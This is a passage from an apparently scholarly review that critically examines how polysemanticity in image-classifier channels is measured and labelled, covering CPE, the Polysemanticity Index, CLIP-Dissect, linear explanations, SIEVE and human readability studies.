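A pure dog channel with varied descriptions scores the same as a channel split between two concepts with uniform descriptions. Going from one concept to two raises the score by 0.15 if the wording is uniform, but by only about 0.06 if it is varied. Raw atom counts are even less informative, rising from 3 to 31 for the pure channel when the wording becomes varied, but only from 31 to 32 when a second concept is added.

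The CPE formula does not depend on which two concepts are involved. Eight patches of dogs and seven of wolves score the same as eight of clocks and seven of cauliflowers, provided the merging step keeps the two words in each pair separate. CPE therefore measures how varied the descriptions are, and that variety can come from unrelated concepts, closely related ones, or different backgrounds behind the same object.

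The same caution applies to the averages of 12.7 and 18.3. An atom that describes at least five patches takes up at least five of the 45 places, so a channel with 18 atoms can have at most six such atoms. At least 12 of its atoms must then describe four patches or fewer. In a channel with 13 atoms, at least five must. Many of the "concepts" counted are words that GPT-4o used for only a few patches, often to fill a third place.

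In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, channel 75 in the last stage scores 0.81, but this score is hard to interpret. The channel's most common atom is "blue", at 27% of the words, which would be about 12 of the 15 patches. "Shark" and "water" are also common, while "yellow" and "burger" appear less often. Most of this could be one concept, sharks in blue water, with a few stray patches. The channel could also respond to the colour blue, with many of the blue patches happening to show sharks. The word "burger" suggests at least some mixing. We can't tell from the score which reading is right, and it is nearly as high as the score of the invented channel divided between two unrelated concepts.

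Some real channels score about 0.5, although the formula cannot give less than 0.70 if the three words for each patch stay distinct. Either GPT-4o repeated a word within a patch, or the merging step joined different words that described the same patch. The published merging rule allows the latter, because it drops one of two atoms if DeBERTa finds that one implies the other or that they are "neutral", meaning that neither implies nor rules out the other. "Dog" and "grass" are neutral in this sense. Since "shark", "water" and "blue" all survived in channel 75, the program can't have merged every neutral pair, but it may have merged some, which would lower a channel's score without making the channel any purer.

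The CPE score also depends on what the describer sees. *CFM* used CPE to compare the neurons in the last layer of a vision transformer with the concepts its own method extracts, and reported lower scores for the concepts. Their score fell further, to 0.814, when the evaluators masked the images. The concepts were the same in both tests, so the second drop came entirely from how the evaluators displayed them. *CFM* concludes that its method "successfully resolves polysemanticity". However, if it kept the original 15 patches and three words, 0.814 is well above the 0.70 of a perfectly uniform set and about equal to the shark channel's score. The concepts may well be purer than the neurons, but the score does not show that each has one meaning.

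### Do people agree with CPE?

Yu and colleagues compared CPE with human judgement on 300 pairs of channels. They drew the pairs from a library of 7,680 sets of patches, which combined their own descriptions with MILAN, an older hand-annotated collection. Three people judged whether the upper or lower set in each pair was more polysemantic, with a middle option for pairs that were too hard to tell apart. The majority view matched CPE on 75% of the pairs. Guessing would match on about 50%, so CPE clearly agrees with human judgement to some extent.

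The raters' judgments depended on instructions that came from the metric. They had to say which set had more "common concepts", meaning concepts that appeared in at least five patches, and their guide listed the same 13 kinds of description that GPT-4o received. Nobody asked them whether the concepts were unrelated. For a set of sharks in blue water, a rater who followed the guide would count "shark", "water" and "blue" as three common concepts, while someone without it might have said that the channel detects sharks.

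The agreement therefore shows that people and GPT-4o reach similar results when they apply similar counting rules. It is much weaker evidence that the rules measure polysemanticity. Testing that would require raters to work from the plain definition, without the list.

Even under the shared rules, raters and CPE can rank channels differently. In the table of invented channels, a pure dog channel with varied descriptions has one common concept and scores 0.85, while a pure channel with uniform descriptions has three common concepts and scores 0.70. Raters who counted common concepts would call the uniform channel more polysemantic, but CPE would call the varied one more polysemantic. This could explain part of the 25% mismatch. Close calls may explain some of the rest, but Yu and colleagues do not report how far apart the scores in each pair were or how often the three raters agreed.

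### Counting groups of pictures

Gupta and Kumar proposed a different measure, the Polysemanticity Index, in an August 2025 preprint, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Their program passes the 50 patches with the highest activation through CLIP, which turns each into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The K-means clustering algorithm then sorts the 50 embeddings separately into two, three, four and five groups, and the program keeps the division that separates them best.

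The index combines three scores for this division:

- **S, separation.** For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart. S is the average over all patches.
- **Q, match with classes.** This is the normalised mutual information between the groups and the class labels of the images. It is 1 if each group corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if the groups tell us nothing about the class.
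- **D, nameability.** The program averages the embeddings in a group and compares the result with 1,602 short captions. D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the groups.

Any of these scores could be above zero by chance, so the program also computes each one many times on scrambled data, as a null model. It then measures how far the real score lies above the scrambled ones and maps the result to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³, or 0.125.

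Gupta and Kumar applied the index to stages 3 and 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes. Channel 1680 in stage 4 has a high score, and its top patches divide almost evenly between column-like vertical structures and foliage. Channel 1721 has a lower score and responds consistently to dog faces. Most of the high-scoring channels in stage 4 were best described by two or three groups, and very few needed four or five.

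The program searches only for two to five groups, so this count of two or three does not mean that the channels carry two or three concepts. Even a perfectly pure channel would be split into at least two groups. Channel 1721 also divides into small groups, by the pose of the dog. A channel with eight concepts would be assigned five groups at most. Because the word counts ranged from three to 45, they would differ from the group counts on almost any channel, whatever it contained.

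### A null model that changes nothing

The index depends on its scrambled data lacking the structure of the real data. For Q, the program shuffles the patches among the groups at random, which destroys any link between groups and classes. For S, it rotates all the embeddings together, which leaves their structure intact.

If R is a rotation and zᵢ and zⱼ are two embeddings, then

(Rzᵢ) · (Rzⱼ) = zᵢ · zⱼ

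so the angle between any two patches is the same after the rotation as before it. The silhouette depends only on distances between patches, and K-means forms its groups from distances too. The rotated data therefore has exactly the same groups and the same silhouette, much as turning a photograph of a crowd upside down leaves everyone standing next to the same people. Gupta and Kumar note that rotations preserve distances, but they also describe the procedure as one that destroys the geometric structure S measures. Both statements can't be right.

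With this null model, the calibrated S should be 0.5 for every channel, pure or mixed, because the real score always equals the scrambled ones. Yet the paper reports that S alone perfectly separates the stage 4 channels from the null data. The program may have differed from the paper's description, for example by rotating each embedding separately. Or K-means, which starts from random positions, may have produced slightly different groups on each run. Because the calibration divides by the spread of the scrambled scores, a spread near zero would turn a tiny difference into a very large one. Whatever the cause, the perfect separation is not evidence that the patches form distinct groups.

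This problem does not affect Q and D, which also separate real channels from null data, though less cleanly. If we pick one real channel of stage 4 and one null case at random, the real one has the higher Q about 93% of the time and the higher D about 87% of the time. But a pure channel can pass both tests. Suppose a channel detects cat faces, and its patches form one group of tabbies and one of Persian cats. ImageNet has a class for each, so the groups match the classes and Q is high, although few people would call the channel polysemantic.

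D has a related weakness. The formula checks each of a channel's groups separately for a clear best caption, so two groups could have the same one, although Gupta and Kumar present D as a measure of whether the groups are distinct from one another. The 1,602 captions also cover only 267 concepts, each worded in six ways. Unless the program treats the six wordings as one, a group's best and second-best matches could be two wordings of the same concept, and the gap between them would not show how clear the group's meaning is.

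*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has a measure that does compare the groups. It splits a neuron's example patches into subsets, adds up the embeddings in each, and checks how far the sums point in the same direction. The more they diverge, the higher the neuron's polysemanticity score. Two sets of dog faces in different poses should get a low score, while clocks and cauliflowers should get a high one. The paper also tested an alternative that measures how much more uniform each subset is than the whole, but it did worse in a user study. Comparing the subsets is closer to the definition of polysemanticity, although what counts as related depends on the model that produces the embeddings.

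The Polysemanticity Index is also unstable. Gupta and Kumar ranked the channels using 50 patches and again using 40. The top 40 are all among the top 50, so the two rankings share most of their data, yet their correlation was only 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 10 patches, it dropped to 0.21. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust in the main text, but say in the caption to the same result that they are still sensitive to the number of patches. The index also changed when they replaced CLIP's text encoder. Across 200 neurons, the old and new values of D had a correlation of about 0.21. A researcher who used the index to choose the ten most polysemantic channels could get quite a different ten after a small change in the settings.

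Gupta and Kumar tested whether the groups are related to what activates a channel. For ten high-scoring channels, they took an image that strongly activated the channel, replaced the patch responsible, and measured the change in activation. Activation rose by 0.15 on average when the new patch came from the same group, and fell when it came from the channel's other group or from an unrelated neuron. Placing a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position.

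They take this as causal evidence for the groups, and it does suggest that the division is not arbitrary. But the drop for the other group is odd, because every patch in both groups is among the 50 that activate the channel most, and a channel that detects both things should respond strongly to either. Perhaps a piece of foliage pasted into a picture of columns looks too unnatural to have its usual effect. If so, the experiment partly measures how well the new patch fits its surroundings, which alone would give a patch from the same group an advantage.

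### Which layers are most polysemantic?

The two measures give opposite results for how polysemanticity changes with depth. Gupta and Kumar found much higher scores in stage 4 than in stage 3, with the median channel in stage 4 scoring higher than three-quarters of the channels in stage 3. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges as networks build abstract representations and pack them into fewer neurons. Yu and colleagues found that polysemanticity peaks in the middle of the network and is lowest in stage 4. They found this pattern in both ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, so the choice of network does not explain the conflict.

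A likelier explanation is that channels detect different kinds of things in the two stages, and the measures respond to this difference in opposite ways. According to Gupta and Kumar, the top-scoring channels in stage 3 tend to detect textures and simple patterns, such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in stage 4 detect objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels.

The top patches of a pure fur channel in stage 3 might show a terrier, a bear, a rug and the collar of a coat. Each patch gets the word "fur" plus other words that vary between patches, so CPE is high. The Polysemanticity Index should be low, because fur appears in many classes and groups of its patches will not match any of them well. For a channel in stage 4 that responds to clocks and cauliflowers, GPT-4o can describe the channel by repeating a few words, which keeps CPE down. The patches also form two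 groups that match two classes and have obvious names, which raises the index.

In this example, CPE could rate the pure channel as more polysemantic than the mixed one, and the index would do the reverse. Both depth trends could then appear even if the share of channels with unrelated concepts were the same in every stage. This is a conjecture, but it follows from what raises each score, and it means that neither trend alone shows that polysemanticity changes with depth.

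The studies also choose their patches differently, which could matter just as much. Yu and colleagues pick them by relevance, and Gupta and Kumar by activation. When Yu and colleagues compared ResNets with different numbers of layers, they found that CPE rises with network size and concluded that more complex networks are harder to interpret. But when they repeated the comparison with the same networks and formula, this time choosing patches by activation, larger networks had lower scores. Choosing patches by mutual information between channels and image regions gave lower scores than either method.

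Yu and colleagues prefer the result based on relevance because Achtibat and colleagues found that relevance gives more faithful explanations. That is a good reason to use relevance for explaining predictions, but it doesn't show that relevance more accurately captures everything a channel responds to. Yu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and until someone does, the claim that larger networks are more polysemantic should be limited to one way of selecting patches.

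The dataset can shift the scores in a similar way. CLIP's ResNet-50 had a higher CPE than the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's channels have to cover more concepts because its training data contains far more categories. They also point out that the top patches came from ImageNet, which CLIP was not trained on. If a channel's preferred subject is missing from the dataset, its 15 top patches will all be near misses, which are likely to look mixed. Either or both of these causes could explain the higher score.

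### Leaving the number of groups open

Two papers from 2026 avoid fixing the number of groups in advance. One of them, *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), clusters a neuron's responses with a method that automatically sets the number of concepts for each neuron. It also avoids the rules for passing relevance backwards through a network, which have to be adapted to each type of architecture, so the same procedure can be applied to convolutional networks and transformers. Lee and colleagues describe the result as the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity across the two.

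According to its abstract, *SPICE* investigates how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture, but the abstract does not identify the layers where it is highest, so the paper cannot be cited in support of either Yu and colleagues or Gupta and Kumar in the dispute over depth. An automatic count would remove one of the faults described above, since a pure channel could come out with a single group, but the other faults would remain. The program would still need a threshold for how different two patches must be to belong to separate groups, and choosing it raises the same question of how unrelated two concepts need to be. A finer threshold would divide dog faces by pose, and a coarser one would put ships and cars together.

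In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar also replace their first index. They write that the field still lacks a principled continuous measure of polysemanticity, and propose a new one. They fit a statistical model that treats a neuron's responses as a mixture of overlapping groups and infers the number of groups from the data. The score combines this number with the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups, which measures how little they overlap. Two groups that overlap heavily therefore add less to the score than two that are far apart.

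Unlike CPE and its predecessor, the new index has been tested against known answers. On a toy benchmark where the true degree of mixing is known, its ranking had a correlation of 0.755 with the truth, and it did better than seven other measures. A harder test used a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, which is addition as on a clock, where 11 plus 3 is 2. Researchers understand what the neurons in such a network compute, because their activity breaks down into a few regular waves. Here the correlation was only 0.255. With so many neurons, a correlation this size is very unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the ranking. The neurons of an image classifier are probably less regular, so there is little reason to expect the index to do better there.

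Gupta and Kumar found that language models were more polysemantic than vision models by about 0.8 standard deviations across six architectures, and they call this a robust law. The gap may be real, but the comparison is valid only if differences between texts and differences between images are on the same scale, which the arithmetic test does not address.

All of these measures rely on another model, whether GPT-4o, CLIP or a statistical one, to determine when two things differ. *MonoQPM* (2026) tries to avoid this by testing whether the difference matters to the classifier. It starts from QPM, an image classifier whose final layer either counts a feature towards a class or ignores it, with no weights in between. It then splits polysemantic features into their separate concepts and measures how well the classifier predicts with the split features in place of the original ones. This is possible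 because the final layer shows exactly which classes each new concept supports. According to *MonoQPM*, this layer also rules out superposition among the features, so the effect of polysemanticity can be studied separately.

Of these measures, only such a test could distinguish a mixture of concepts that lowers the network's accuracy from one that merely confuses the person looking at the patches. However, it does not count the concepts in each channel, and a result from QPM may not apply to an ordinary ResNet, whose final layer gives every channel some weight for every class.

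## What a single written label leaves out

Most labelling methods assign each channel one word or phrase, even if the channel responds to several concepts. The label for a polysemantic channel can name one concept and omit the others, or it can be broad enough to cover them all but also include many things the channel does not respond to.

### A channel split 60 to 40

Suppose a channel fires strongly on 100 images in a hypothetical dataset of 10,000. Sixty of them show clocks, 40 show cauliflowers, and no other image in the dataset shows either. A labeller might write "clock", or might cover both with "things found in a kitchen", which fits 400 images, including those 100.

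| Label | Share of the firing it covers | Share of fitting images that leave the channel silent | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 60% | 0% | 0.77 |
| things found in a kitchen | 100% | 75% | 0.49 |
| clock or cauliflower | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Someone who relies on "clock" won't expect 40 of the 100 firings, and someone who relies on the kitchen label will expect 300 that never happen. It matters which error the labeller made, because the first label needs another concept and the second needs narrowing. A reader can't tell which it was from the words without the two percentages. The correlation doesn't help much either, because a label that was both too narrow and too broad could also score 0.49.

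### How the labellers choose

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to label channels automatically, according to Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*. It relies on Broden, a dataset in which people marked the concepts in each image pixel by pixel. The program finds the pixels where the channel's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the pixels marked for each concept:

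IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

N is the set of pixels where the channel fires, and C is the set marked with the concept. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two sets are identical. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, provided it scores above 0.04. If N and C are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach that threshold.

If we count images instead of pixels, the invented channel has an IoU of 0.60 with "clock" and 0.40 with "cauliflower". The program labels the channel "clock" and drops "cauliflower", although the IoU for "cauliflower" is ten times the threshold. If nobody had marked clocks in Broden, the program would label the same channel a cauliflower detector.

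*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured whether labels were too narrow or too broad, mainly in the last layer of a ResNet-18. On average, a Network Dissection label covered 14% of the area where the channel fired most strongly, and the channel fired that strongly in only 15% of the area the label covered. The typical label was therefore both too narrow and too broad. Polysemantic channels can't be the only reason, because most of these labels named whole scenes, which fill the image, while the channel fires in a small part of it.

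MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in free text instead of choosing labels from a list. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), MILAN's developers collected human descriptions of 20,000 neurons and trained a model to imitate them. For a new channel, the model uses the 15 most activating images and selects a description that is likely for those images but unlikely in general. It produces only one description, even if nine of the images show clocks and six show cauliflowers.

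MILAN's descriptions are often vague. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) ran MILAN on 512 channels of a CLIP network, and it labelled 168 of them "text". The paper's own method, which shows the images that activate a channel most to GPT-4V, a vision-language model, often found that such a channel responded to a particular word, or to text from a particular source such as video games.

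CLIP-Dissect needs neither marked pixels nor human descriptions. It takes a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English, and uses CLIP to estimate how well each word fits each image. It then gives every word t a score based on the channel's 100 most activating images:

score(t) = Σₓ log[1 + w(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − log p(t)

Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for image x, and w(x) is a weight that falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The last term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of many other channels.

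This formula can produce either error. Suppose CLIP gives "clock" a probability of 50% on each clock picture and almost zero on the cauliflowers, with the two mixed evenly through the ranking. The sum for "clock" is then about −213, mostly because of the 40 cauliflowers. A vague word that gets only 11% on every picture scores higher, at −209. The last term lowers the scores of vague words because they fit other channels too, so the chosen label depends on how common the vague word is elsewhere in the layer.

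Bai and colleagues found an extreme case of a vague label scoring well. They compared several methods' labels for a ResNet-152 with the human descriptions in MILAN's collection. Labelling every channel "depictions" gave an average similarity of 0.25 on one measure, while the best real method got 0.20. The same label also scored higher than every method on the two other measures they tried. Different people's descriptions of the same channel often disagreed, which may be why such a vague word was the safest guess.

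Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions each top-activating image, has a language model summarise what the captions share, and then tests the candidate labels on generated images. Summarising favours labels general enough to fit all the captions. For one channel that they considered uninterpretable or polysemantic, the method produced the label "patterned items". They also built a variant that keeps several of the best labels, as long as they are not too similar.

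Hoang and colleagues remove some images before labelling starts, because GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no obvious common concept. Their program takes the top 50 images and keeps the 36 that are most alike according to CLIP. A minority concept that accounts for 14 images or fewer can therefore be removed entirely, with no sign of it in the label. The invented channel, with 30 clocks and 20 cauliflowers in its top 50, would still have at least six cauliflowers after filtering, too few to get their own label but perhaps enough to make the label for clocks less clear.

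### Concepts below the top patches

So far, the images shown to the labeller have included the cauliflowers, but they may never include a second concept that activates the channel less strongly.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network comes from its most activating images. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The 15 most activating images, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect. That is about nine times the 0.03% they would account for if all images mattered equally, but still a very small share. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% of the effect and the top half for 77%.

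One channel in the network's last stage, number 136, responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The labelling methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared with theirs found only the snow. (The two roles may not be wholly unrelated, since some of ImageNet's dogs are pulling sleds.)

La Rosa and colleagues looked for such cases systematically by using K-means to divide each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges and searching for the best description of each range. Channel 368 was best described as windmills, closets or amusement parks, depending on the range. Channel 455 responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose.

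La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels by eye and judged about 85% to be polysemantic when they counted all five activation ranges. An earlier inspection of 128 channels, which considered only the highest activations, had found 31%. It is hard to say where between these figures the true share lies. In the weakest range, 93% of channels got a default description such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of description. The researchers also found that weaker activations often come from the surroundings of the object that causes the strong ones. A channel that fires strongly for a windmill and weakly for the sky behind it is a weak case of polysemanticity. They call their judgement subjective and offer the figures only as an indication.

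The dataset can also make a pure channel look mixed further down its ranking of images. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng found that labels fit the top 0.1% of images fairly well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show other things. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, which is exactly 0.1% of the total. Even a perfect detector for one class would have no images of that class left to rank after the top 0.1%, so the next images would have to show something else. Labels for colours, which appear in far more photographs, fit the lower-ranked images better.

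These objections weaken the 85% figure more than they weaken the snow channel example, where the dogs form a recognisable group of their own. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless avoid the lower ranges because they consider weak activations too ambiguous to interpret. That choice makes labels more reliable for the strongest responses but leaves most of the channel's effect undescribed.

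### Labels with more than one part

One fix is to let a label list several concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to join concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. The program searches for the formula with the highest IoU. For the invented channel, it would find "clock OR cauliflower", which has a perfect IoU.

Describing each channel of an image classifier with a formula of ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. That is a 68% improvement, but the formula still overlaps poorly with the channel's activity. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a longer formula can raise the score without describing the channel better, because each OR can pick up a few more pixels. A formula joined by ORs also does not show whether its concepts are related, so Mu and Andreas had to check this themselves. They found that 31% of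 channels were polysemantic and judged that the other 69% had learned a meaningful combination.

There are too many possible formulas to try, so the program uses beam search, which keeps only the few best formulas of each length and extends those. It can miss a good combination whose parts score badly alone. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted kind. They found that 10–40% of the explanations from beam search were not the best available when concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "white" do. This problem is less likely for a simple mixture of two concepts such as clocks and cauliflowers, which seldom share pixels.

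Formulas treat a channel as either on or off. The linear explanations that Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024 predict how strongly it fires:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ · P(concept 2 | image) + …

SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates the probability that each concept is present. The program fits the weights to the channel's activations on all the training images, both strong and weak. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops sooner if another would bring too little improvement. The explanation for the snow channel begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The weights describe how strongly the channel responds to a concept, not how often. If the invented channel fired equally strongly for clocks and cauliflowers, both would have the same weight, and the weights would not show the 60/40 split.

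To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict each channel's activations on 10,000 new images from the explanation alone. They call this simulation. For the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlations between predicted and actual activations were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
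| Linear explanations, concepts from dataset labels | 0.29 |
| Linear explanations, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 |

Several weighted concepts predict a channel about twice as well as the best single label. But single labels for real channels do far worse than both of the bad labels for the invented channel, whose correlations were 0.77 and 0.49. So leaving out a second concept can't be the whole reason real labels fail. Part of the difference is that the invented channel was either on or off, while a real one varies slightly over thousands of images in ways that no short description would predict.

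A stricter test replaced the channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the replacement was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than using the channel's average activation for every image. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and no earlier method scored above 0.022, so even the best of these descriptions loses nearly all of what the channel contributes.

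SIEVE, a method from Ji and colleagues (2026), first keeps only the channels with a clear preference, meaning those whose activation at the 99th percentile is at least ten times the median. For each of these channels, it crops the 20 most activating images to the responsible region, sorts the crops into groups, and finds the two best-fitting phrases for each group. It then uses a text-to-image model to generate new images of each phrase and runs them through the network. The activation rate is the share of these images that push the channel above the level it exceeds on only 1% of ordinary images. For one channel in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both phrases came from images that had activated the channel strongly.

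This design suits the 60/40 channel well. The channel's top 20 images would contain about 12 clocks and 8 cauliflowers, which should fall into separate groups with their own names. Generated pictures of either object should also activate the channel.

SIEVE's headline average activation rate for ResNet-50 is 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. However, SIEVE discards every phrase that scores below the initial average, then recalculates the average from the rest, which necessarily raises it. Without this verification step, the rate is 73%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 58%, though it still benefits from the removal of the least distinctive channels at the start.

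PRISM, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, applies the same idea to language models. It groups the text passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes each group separately, so one feature can have several descriptions.

### A property with no name

Calling a channel polysemantic because it responds to both clocks and cauliflowers assumes that these are two concepts. The channel may instead detect one visual property that they share and that people have no word for. The labeller would then list examples of that property as though they were separate concepts, and the channel would appear polysemantic only because of our vocabulary.

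Labelling methods make this kind of mistake even with properties that have common names. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect labelled one channel in an early layer "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. The human annotators made the second mistake too. Mu and Andreas describe a supposed bullring detector that turned out to respond to fields in general. If English had no word for stripes, someone looking at the first channel's top patches might see zebras, barcodes and deckchairs, and consider the channel polysemantic.

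To test the objection that a channel responds to a shared property, researchers can check whether other things with that property also activate it. Suppose someone proposes that clocks and cauliflowers share a pale surface divided into small, regular segments. Popcorn, keypads and cobblestones should then activate the channel too, and a clock with a plain face and two hands should not. If only clocks and cauliflowers activate it, whatever their surface, the proposal is wrong. Researchers must choose the new images before seeing how the channel responds to them. Otherwise they could collect whatever activates it and invent a property to match.

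A successful prediction of this kind would be strong evidence for a single property, but a failure rules out only the proposed property, and a defender can always suggest another. At some point the suggestions stop being informative, because "looks like either a clock or a cauliflower" is also a property, and it predicts nothing new. Anyone who claims that a shared property exists should have to describe it well enough for others to find new examples.

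The existing evidence on the real clock-and-cauliflower channel leans against the objection. The image that Hesse and colleagues optimised for this channel is a patchwork of clocks and cauliflowers. If the channel responded to a single property shared by both, the image might have shown one consistent pattern instead. The full test could conveniently use the generated images in SIEVE.

If a channel passed, there would be no mixture in the network to separate. The label "clock" would still mislead people just as much, and they would need varied examples or a new word to understand what the channel detects.

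### What tests of labels measure

The usual way to check a label is to ask people whether it fits the images that activate the channel most. Oikarinen and Weng did this for 500 channels labelled by CLIP-Dissect. Two evaluators looked at each channel's ten most activating images and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. The average score was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng suggest reading as the labels describing 65.5% of the channels well.

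The guidelines make that reading doubtful. Evaluators had to answer "maybe" if the label fitted three to six of the ten images, or if it fitted most of them but was too generic. For the invented channel, "clock" would get 0.5 because it fits only six images, and the kitchen label would also get 0.5 because it fits all ten but is too generic. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between the two errors that a reader most needs to tell apart.

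In a larger study, paid online raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They gave randomly picked labels an average of 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's labels are clearly better than chance, but the raters seem to have been lenient, since a random word should fit almost no channel.

Tests with generated images are good at catching labels that are too broad, but much worse at catching omissions. Suppose a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. If the label is "things found in a kitchen", most of the generated kitchen pictures won't activate the channel, which shows that the label is too broad. If the label is "clock", every generated picture could activate the channel, giving the label an activation rate of 100%. The test would then miss the channel's response to cauliflowers, because none of the pictures were generated to show one.

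Hoang and colleagues use a more demanding comparison. Their program generates images of the proposed concept and of its closest relatives, such as tennis merchandise for a channel labelled "NFL team merchandise", and calculates how often images of the concept activate the channel more than images of the relatives. The NFL label scored 0.984, which shows that it is specific among similar things. But the second concept in a polysemantic channel is by definition unrelated to the first, so a list of close relatives would not include it. If a channel responded to both clocks and cauliflowers, the comparison images for "clock" might show sundials and hourglasses, but not cauliflowers.

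Simulation can catch both errors, because it uses new images of every kind and penalises missed firings as well as false ones. It is the best of these tests of accuracy, but it relies on SigLIP to interpret the label. The human raters judged whether the label matched images shown with it, and were not asked to predict from the label alone what else would activate the channel. People might do better than SigLIP, since they can guess what a clumsy phrase was meant to say, or they might do worse. A model that matches images with text may accept both a bird and a building machine as a "crane", while a person who reads the word will probably think of only one.

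## How well people can read individual channels

People can read a channel without a label by looking at the images that activate it most. To measure how much they learn this way, researchers ask them to predict which new images will activate the channel. Neither the ratings of labels nor the human check of CPE required such predictions. On the easiest image pairs, people are right about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They do no better on larger networks and much worse on slightly harder pairs. Polysemantic channels are an obvious possible cause of these errors, though people can pass the standard task even when a channel responds to several concepts.

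### A choice between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task and applied it to InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). A participant sees nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the channel strongly.

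Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images made by feature visualisation. Without references, they were close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. The synthetic images were less useful for predicting a unit's response to real photographs, even though one argument for them is that they isolate what the unit responds to.

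A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also varied the number of reference images. Accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images when people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

Methods for making synthetic images have since improved. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of one method, MACO, in which 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and predicted which copy activated the unit more. It reports that they did significantly better with MACO's images than with the older kind. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its images were easier to understand than MACO's in a study with 58 participants. Both improvements are over other synthetic images, which are easier to beat than photographs.

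### Nine networks and no gain from scale

A larger network has more channels, so more features might have their own channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units in larger networks are easier to read. They compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. They drew 767 units at random, about 85 per network, and showed each unit to 30 people. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

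With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people did no better on networks with more weights or more training images. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the channels of the more accurate networks were no easier to read.

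Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on. They left out the transformers because they found no method they trusted for generating the images. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were much more readable than those from the ordinary version, but photographs still worked far better.

In most networks, a layer's depth did not predict how well people could read its units. The exceptions were the two CLIP networks, whose later layers were easier to read. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset makes later layers more readable and early ones less readable. But the CLIP networks also learned from captions rather than class labels, so the captions could equally be the cause.

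### Why people can pass on a mixed channel

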